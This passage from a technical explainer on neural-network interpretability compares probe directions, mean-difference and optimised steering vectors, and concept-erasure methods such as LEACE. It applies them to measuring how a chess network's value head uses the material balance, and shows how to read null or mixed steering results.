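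Sparse features do better when researchers choose and label them more carefully. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used tags from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange to match features to topics, and chose a separate strength for each feature. On several topics, the features steered about as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and scores 0.615 on AxBench. The low score for sparse features in the table thus partly reflects poor labels. The topics in this study may also have been easier, since prompting the model to write about them worked better too.

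Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, come closest to the comparison that a chess value head needs. Instead of comparing two fixed directions, they vary one continuously from probe to mean difference:

**w**_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ **d**

Here **d** is the mean difference, Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction gives little weight to signals that vary for reasons unrelated to the concept, as a good probe does. As λ grows, the direction approaches **d**. The comparison uses strengths at which every direction changes the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

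In three language models, detection was best when λ was close to the average variance of the activations, while steering was best at 10 to 316 times that value. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. In the earlier example with two units, a λ equal to the average variance gives 45% at equal length. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better. That gain shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text for fitting and steering, so it may be due more to the texts than to the direction.

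This design would also work easily for material. For a numerical concept, ridge regression gives the weights (Σ + λI)⁻¹cov(**z**, c), where Σ is here the covariance of all the activations. Raising the ridge penalty λ therefore gradually turns the probe direction towards the average change in activation per pawn. A researcher could plot the probe's accuracy and the evaluation shift against λ and add the optimised direction for reference.

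### What may not carry over to a value head

*AxBench* scores a steered model higher for expressing more of the concept, as long as the text remains relevant and fluent. A chess network's evaluation, however, should rise by a particular amount. If a pawn is worth 0.3, a direction that adds 0.9 per pawn is worse than one that adds 0.3, though it would probably score higher if only the strength of the effect counted. Methods could therefore rank differently on chess value networks than they do in *AxBench*.

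Damage is also easier to see in a language model's text than in a chess network's evaluations. An overly strong vector makes a language model write nonsense, which a judge can penalise, but a damaged value head still returns a number between −1 and 1. Side effects are harder to match in chess too. Sadeghi and Becker could match them on text unrelated to truthfulness or sentiment, but every chess position has a material balance.

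Mean differences have a strong record but may not work everywhere either. Poupart and colleagues found that they failed to steer a simple network that chooses between two routes through a grid. Before the choice, the network's activation is the same whichever route it then takes, so there is no difference to average. In one test, the network took the upper route with probability 0.43 without steering, 0.41 with the mean difference and 0.82 with a gradient-based vector. Material doesn't have this problem because it is a property of the position and changes the activation before any move is chosen.

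Averages can also fail because large responses in individual pairs of examples can cancel in the mean. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026) makes this point in steering a neural network for particle physics. If an extra pawn changed a chess network's activations in opposite directions in open and closed positions, the average change could be close to zero even though the network responded strongly in both.

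### Strong effects and clear meanings

If a researcher fixes a probe direction before looking at the evaluation, steering along it can fail to change the evaluation as predicted, whereas an optimised direction is chosen because it moves the evaluation. If the probe direction has the right sign and the right effect per pawn, and outperforms the controls for related concepts, that is good evidence that the network uses the information the probe detects.

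A probe direction easily loses this advantage, for example when the researcher tries 15 layers, three penalties and both signs and reports only the best of the 90 combinations. The direction has then been optimised too, by selection from a short list.

Optimised directions can reveal an effect that the probe misses because of how it cancels noise, and they show how far a vector of a given length can move the evaluation. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) notes that vectors trained by gradient descent can give strong control, but are harder to interpret and have more settings to tune. How they rank against other trained vectors can also change between networks. In Maia-1500, Poupart and colleagues' gradient vectors raised the log-probability of puzzle solutions by 0.40, compared with 0.38 for three trained alternatives. In Maia-1100, the gradient vectors raised it least, by 0.43 compared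 with 0.44 or 0.45.

The best result in *AxBench* among these directions came from training one vector both to detect a concept and to steer with it. A chess version could learn to predict the material balance and to reproduce the effect of an extra pawn on the evaluation. Its effect on the evaluation would then not count as independent evidence, but its effect on the policy head might. For example, a player who is ahead in material usually benefits from exchanging pieces, so the vector should make exchanges more likely even though nobody trained it to.

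## What does it mean if the evaluation does not move?

Suppose that an extra pawn on the board adds 0.3 to y, the evaluation before squashing, but steering by one pawn adds only 0.01. The first thing to check is how precise this result is. If the effect varies between positions with a standard deviation of 0.4, the average over 100 positions has a standard error of 0.04. That rules out the full effect of 0.3 but not a quarter of it. With 10,000 positions the standard error is 0.004, which is small enough to rule out even a tenth of the full effect.

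Even a precise null result tests only one vector at one layer, so the evaluation may still depend on material. The vector may be the wrong one, like the probe direction whose effects cancelled in the two-unit example. The positions may also be so decided already that tanh makes the change too small to see. The remaining causes depend on what the network does with the vector after it is added.

### The layer is too late or too early

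A steering vector is added too late if the remaining layers no longer use that part of the activations. *Line of Sight* (2025) gives an example from a model that takes both images and text. Steering the image tokens had less effect at deeper layers, and setting them all to zero after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of the model's text, presumably because other tokens already held the information.

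Leela T82 shows a similar shift. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) replaced the activation of one square at a time with its activation from a slightly altered position. The square with the altered piece had the most influence on the choice of move in the early layers, but the destination square of the next move had the most in the last layers. A vector that marks an extra pawn on its own square may therefore have little effect late in the trunk. T82's value head reads all 64 squares, but the evaluation will move only if the head responds to that particular direction.

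A vector added too early has to persist until a later layer uses it. Shih and colleagues tested this in two language models by adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later layer. If the layers in between had already transformed the vector into something else, its effect would have remained after the subtraction. In all fourteen cases, subtracting the vector still removed the effect until late in the network, around blocks 22 to 24 in one model and 18 to 25 in the other.

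A researcher can repeat this test in a chess network and also steer at each layer in turn, because probing and intervention worked best at different layers in the pin study.

### Several copies of the information

Imagine that two parts of the network both carry the material balance m, so x₁ = x₂ = m, and that

y = 0.3 × max(x₁, x₂)

If the evaluation y depends on the larger of x₁ and x₂, and the two start equal, subtracting a pawn from x₁ leaves y unchanged because x₂ keeps its old value. Adding a pawn to x₁ raises y by 0.3. If y depended on the smaller of the two instead, only subtraction would change y. Testing only addition or only subtraction can therefore give a null result for a concept that the evaluation uses.

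Language models contain backups of this kind. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied a task in which GPT-2 Small chooses between two names. Three attention heads contribute heavily to this choice, yet removing them lowers the model's margin for the correct name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing both groups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. They also prove that examining components one at a time in the intact network can fail to distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component.

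One way to detect a backup is to remove the main heads and measure how much more the others then matter. The equivalent for steering is to remove the first material direction from the activations, fit a second probe to what is left, and steer along both directions. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects, the network has a backup.

### Later layers restore the original value

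Steering changes the material signal x but leaves the pieces on their squares, so a later layer may be able to recalculate the balance m from the board. Suppose it corrects the signal by a fraction k of the discrepancy:

x′ = x + k(m − x)

With a real extra pawn, x, m and x′ all rise by 1. Steering raises x by 1 but not m, so x′ rises by only 1 − k. If k is 0.9, the evaluation moves by a tenth of the expected amount, even if it depends entirely on x′.

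Several studies have found that language models compensate for interventions. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed the output of one attention layer in a seven-billion-parameter model and found that a later attention layer contributed more. Late feed-forward layers, which normally suppress the model's top prediction, also suppressed it less. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found similar compensation across ordinary text when they removed single attention heads. The compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied widely between inputs and sometimes exceeded the effect lost by removing the head.

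Rushing and Nanda doubted that one mechanism could explain all this. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that a simple rule can. In four language models that judge whether statements are true, they identified one or two neurons that carry just over half of the effect on the verdict. They varied this signal from its normal value (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to its opposite (λ = −1). The contribution E of a later component followed a straight line,

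E(λ) = own + γλ

for 68 of the 81 components they tested. In 52 of these, γ was negative, so the component already opposed the signal before any intervention. Weakening the signal simply reduces the opposition.

Opposition of this kind can't explain why steering has less effect than a real pawn. A component that always opposes the material signal also opposes it when the pawn is real, so the slope measured on real positions already includes its effect. Recalculating material from the board can explain the smaller effect, because the signal fails to match the board only under steering. None of these experiments used a chess network, so whether chess networks recalculate material this way is an open question.

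Material probes at each later layer would help explain why the evaluation did not move. If steering raises the probe reading at layer 8 but the rise is gone by layer 12, while the rise from adding a real pawn persists, the layers in between have restored the old value. The researcher can then repeat the steering with those layers' outputs fixed at their values from the unsteered run. If the evaluation now moves, those layers were compensating.

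### Normalisation rescales the vector

Each of T82's fifteen layers has an attention sublayer and a feed-forward sublayer. Sandmann and colleagues give the calculation for each sublayer f as

**h**′ = LayerNorm(2.34 **h** + f(**h**))

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a square's 768 numbers and divides by their standard deviation. (It then applies a learned scale and shift to each number, which the following example leaves out.)

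Take an activation of four numbers, (1, −1, 1, −1), which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the sublayer outputs zero, the factor 2.34 cancels and only the normalisation matters:

| Vector added | Sum | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | (2, 0, 0, −2) | (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41) |
| (3, 3, −3, −3) | (4, 2, −2, −4) | (1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26) |
| (3, 3, 3, 3) | (4, 2, 4, 2) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
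| (2, −2, 2, −2) | (3, −3, 3, −3) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |

In the first row, normalisation shrinks both the original activation and the added vector to 0.71 of their size. Tripling the vector raises its normalised size only from 0.71 to 0.95, while the original activation falls to 0.32. In the last two rows, normalisation removes the vector because it either adds the same amount to every number in the activation or points along the activation.

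Real sublayers add outputs of their own, which dilute the vector further. If each output had a standard deviation of 1 and was unrelated to the vector, every normalisation would leave

2.34 / √(2.34² + 1) ≈ 92%

of it. After ten sublayers, 43% would remain, and after 28 sublayers only 10%. A real pawn's signal shrinks too, but later layers can write it again from the board. Steering at the end of the trunk avoids the problem, since the value head reads those activations without another normalisation.

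Rescaling also changes the evaluation that was there before. Rushing and Nanda derived a formula for a model's output scores that becomes, for an evaluation calculated as a weighted sum of the normalised activation,

Δy = (S/S′ − 1)y + (S/S′)δ

where S and S′ are the standard deviations before and after the intervention and δ is the vector's own effect. Removing a component usually makes S′ smaller than S and amplifies what is left. They estimate that this may account for 30% of the compensation they measured, whereas Ahmad and colleagues put it at no more than 4.5% in their task.

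Steering usually makes S′ larger. Suppose that δ = 0.3 and S′ = 1.15 S, which requires a vector at right angles to the activation and about 57% as long. Then y rises by 0.26 in a level position and by 0.52 in a lost position with y = −2, but doesn't change in a won position with y = 2, even though δ is the same in all three. These numbers are only illustrative, because T82's value head is not a simple weighted sum. One can check for this problem by rerunning the steered network with every mean and standard deviation held at its unsteered value.

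### Positions that respond differently

The evaluation may use a concept only in some positions. Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves in the solution land on the same square, and found large differences of this kind in how T82 chooses moves. One attention head mattered most when the opponent recaptured on the square of the first move and the player's next move went elsewhere. That head mattered much less in the other groups, and in two of them no single head mattered much. Cruz could also read the opponent's future moves with probes, but replacing the activations on the squares of those moves had no clear effect on T82's choice of move.

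If a steering vector changes the evaluation only in some positions, an average over all of them can hide the effect. For example, a vector that raises y by 0.3 in one position out of ten and does nothing in the rest has an average effect of 0.03. To check for this with a material vector, the researcher can remove a pawn from each test position and plot the resulting change in y against the change from steering. Points along a sloping line would show that steering has a larger effect in positions where a pawn matters more.

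Opposite effects can also cancel, for example between White and Black if the labels ignore the side to move, so it helps to report the two cases separately. A wider spread of effects than random vectors of the same length produce also suggests cancellation. Reporting the win, draw and loss probabilities reveals cases where the chances of a win and a loss fall equally, which leaves v unchanged.

### A turn direction that left the output intact

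In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) report a null result for small language models that they trained with reinforcement learning to play Tic-Tac-Toe. The models read a description of the board and answer with a number, from 1 to 9 for X's moves and from 10 to 18 for O's. In the middle layer of their best model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a linear probe identified whose turn it was with perfect accuracy, even before the training.

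The steering vector was the mean difference between positions with X to move and positions with O to move. Multiples of it were added at six layers while the model generated its answer. If this had reversed the turn, the answer would have jumped from one range of numbers to the other, but it never did. Random directions of equal length disrupted the output. The paper's main text says this happened at the same magnitude as the turn steering, while the appendix says it happened at extreme magnitudes, and neither reports how often.

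The random vectors show that changes at these layers can reach the output, so the null result suggests that the turn direction alone does not determine which player's move the model produces. The later layers may be less sensitive to that direction than to most others, but the test can't prove that they ignore the turn.

One reason Nagar and Tan saw no effect is that the model can work out whose turn it is from the prompt and the number of pieces, both of which contradict the added vector. Another is that they looked for a complete switch of player, so they would have missed a smaller change in the probabilities. A chess evaluation would register a smaller change.

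A second experiment suggests that the choice of layer matters. Nagar and Tan took 100 pairs of boards with different best moves and replaced the activation at the answer position with the one from the paired board. When they did this at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the paired board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the replacement and 12 when the activation came from an unrelated board. The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. Since the move clearly depends on the board, the board's contents had probably not yet reached the answer position in a usable form at those layers.

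### Removing the concept instead of adding to it

Steering tests whether more of a concept is enough to change the evaluation. To test whether the evaluation depends on that information, one can remove it instead. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed such a test for the language model BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They fitted a linear classifier for a property, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this until a newly fitted classifier did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words.

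Removing information about coarse parts of speech, such as noun or verb, lowered the language model's accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing as many random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. A probe could also detect where phrases begin, with 85.1% accuracy, but removing that information did no harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much removal hurt the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier part of the network may use the phrase boundaries, so a removal test, like steering, can be applied too late in the network to have an effect.

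Repeated removal destroys unrelated information, which is a serious flaw. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compares it with two gentler methods. Mean projection removes the mean-difference direction for each class. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) removes all linear information about the concept while changing the activations as little as possible. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each removal, with its accuracy after removing an equal number of random directions in brackets. Without any removal, accuracy is 94%.

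| Method | Grammatical role | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated removal | 9% (5%) | 15% (5%) | 73% (90%) |
| Mean projection | 79% (94%) | 65% (94%) | 87% (94%) |
| LEACE | 87% (94%) | 71% (94%) | 90% (94%) |

Repeated removal used 779 projections for grammatical role, although BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions. Random removal did even more damage in two of the three cases, so the large drops in those cases are not evidence about the property. The other methods used between 12 and 45 projections and always did more damage than random removal.

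For a single number such as the material balance, LEACE amounts to

**h̃** = **h** − (ĉ − c̄)**a**

Here ĉ is the output of an unpenalised least-squares probe, c̄ is its average, and **a** is the pattern calculated from that probe. The method measures the concept along the probe direction but subtracts it along the pattern. In the two-unit example, this removes the concept and nothing else, whereas projecting out the probe direction leaves the evaluation unchanged.

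Removing the material direction from a chess network may leave the average evaluation unchanged, because some positions lose an advantage and others lose a deficit. The slope of the evaluation on material is a better measure of the effect. If the slope falls from 0.3 per pawn to near zero, and removing random directions doesn't do this, the evaluation depends on something that the procedure removed.

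*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the method assumes one can remove a property without disturbing anything else. This is doubtful in chess. According to *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), if two directions have a cosine of ρ, projecting out one shrinks the other to √(1 − ρ²) of its length. If the material and mobility directions have a cosine of 0.6, removing the first shortens the second by 20%. A different linear edit can preserve the second direction exactly, but it has to amplify other parts of the activation, and by more as the two directions get closer.

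Erasure can also fail in the opposite way, by leaving information about the concept behind. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) constructs a small example in which a non-linear boundary still separates two groups after LEACE. A chess network's later layers are non-linear, so they could use information that survives in this way. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that even a linear score can remain informative, because LEACE makes the groups' average scores equal but can leave one group's scores usually higher than the other's. For example, if one group has nine scores of 1 and one of −9, and the other has nine of −1 and one of 9, both average zero, but a random score from the first group is higher than one from the second 81% of the time.

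Elazar and colleagues also gave BERT the removed labels back and retrained its final layers. For coarse parts of speech, this raised accuracy to 97.3%, above the original 94.1%. Retrained layers can evidently learn to use the labels in new ways, so recovered accuracy is only weak evidence about the original network. Fitting new linear and non-linear probes at later layers would show more directly whether the concept is gone.

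### From results to conclusions

The table assumes that the researcher fixed the direction, layer and expected effect beforehand.

| Sign | Size | Specificity | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | As predicted | Controls for related concepts fail to match it | The evaluation probably uses this direction for the concept, at this layer and in such positions |
| As predicted | As predicted | A related concept does as well | The evaluation responds to something the two directions share |
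| As predicted | Too small | Controls fail to match it | The evaluation uses the direction weakly, or later layers reduce its effect |
| As predicted | Too large | Other concepts' readings change too | The vector carries more than the concept |
| Reversed | Any | Any | The labels have the wrong perspective, or the direction does not represent the concept as expected |
| Mixed | Near zero on average | Wider spread than for random vectors | The direction matters in some positions, but its meaning is unclear |
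| None | Near zero, with a wide margin of error | Not measurable | None |
| None | Near zero, with a narrow margin of error | Random vectors also do nothing | The vectors may be too short or at the wrong layer |
| None | Near zero, with a narrow margin of error | Random vectors do change the evaluation | Adding this vector here is not enough to move the evaluation, which may still use the concept in another form |
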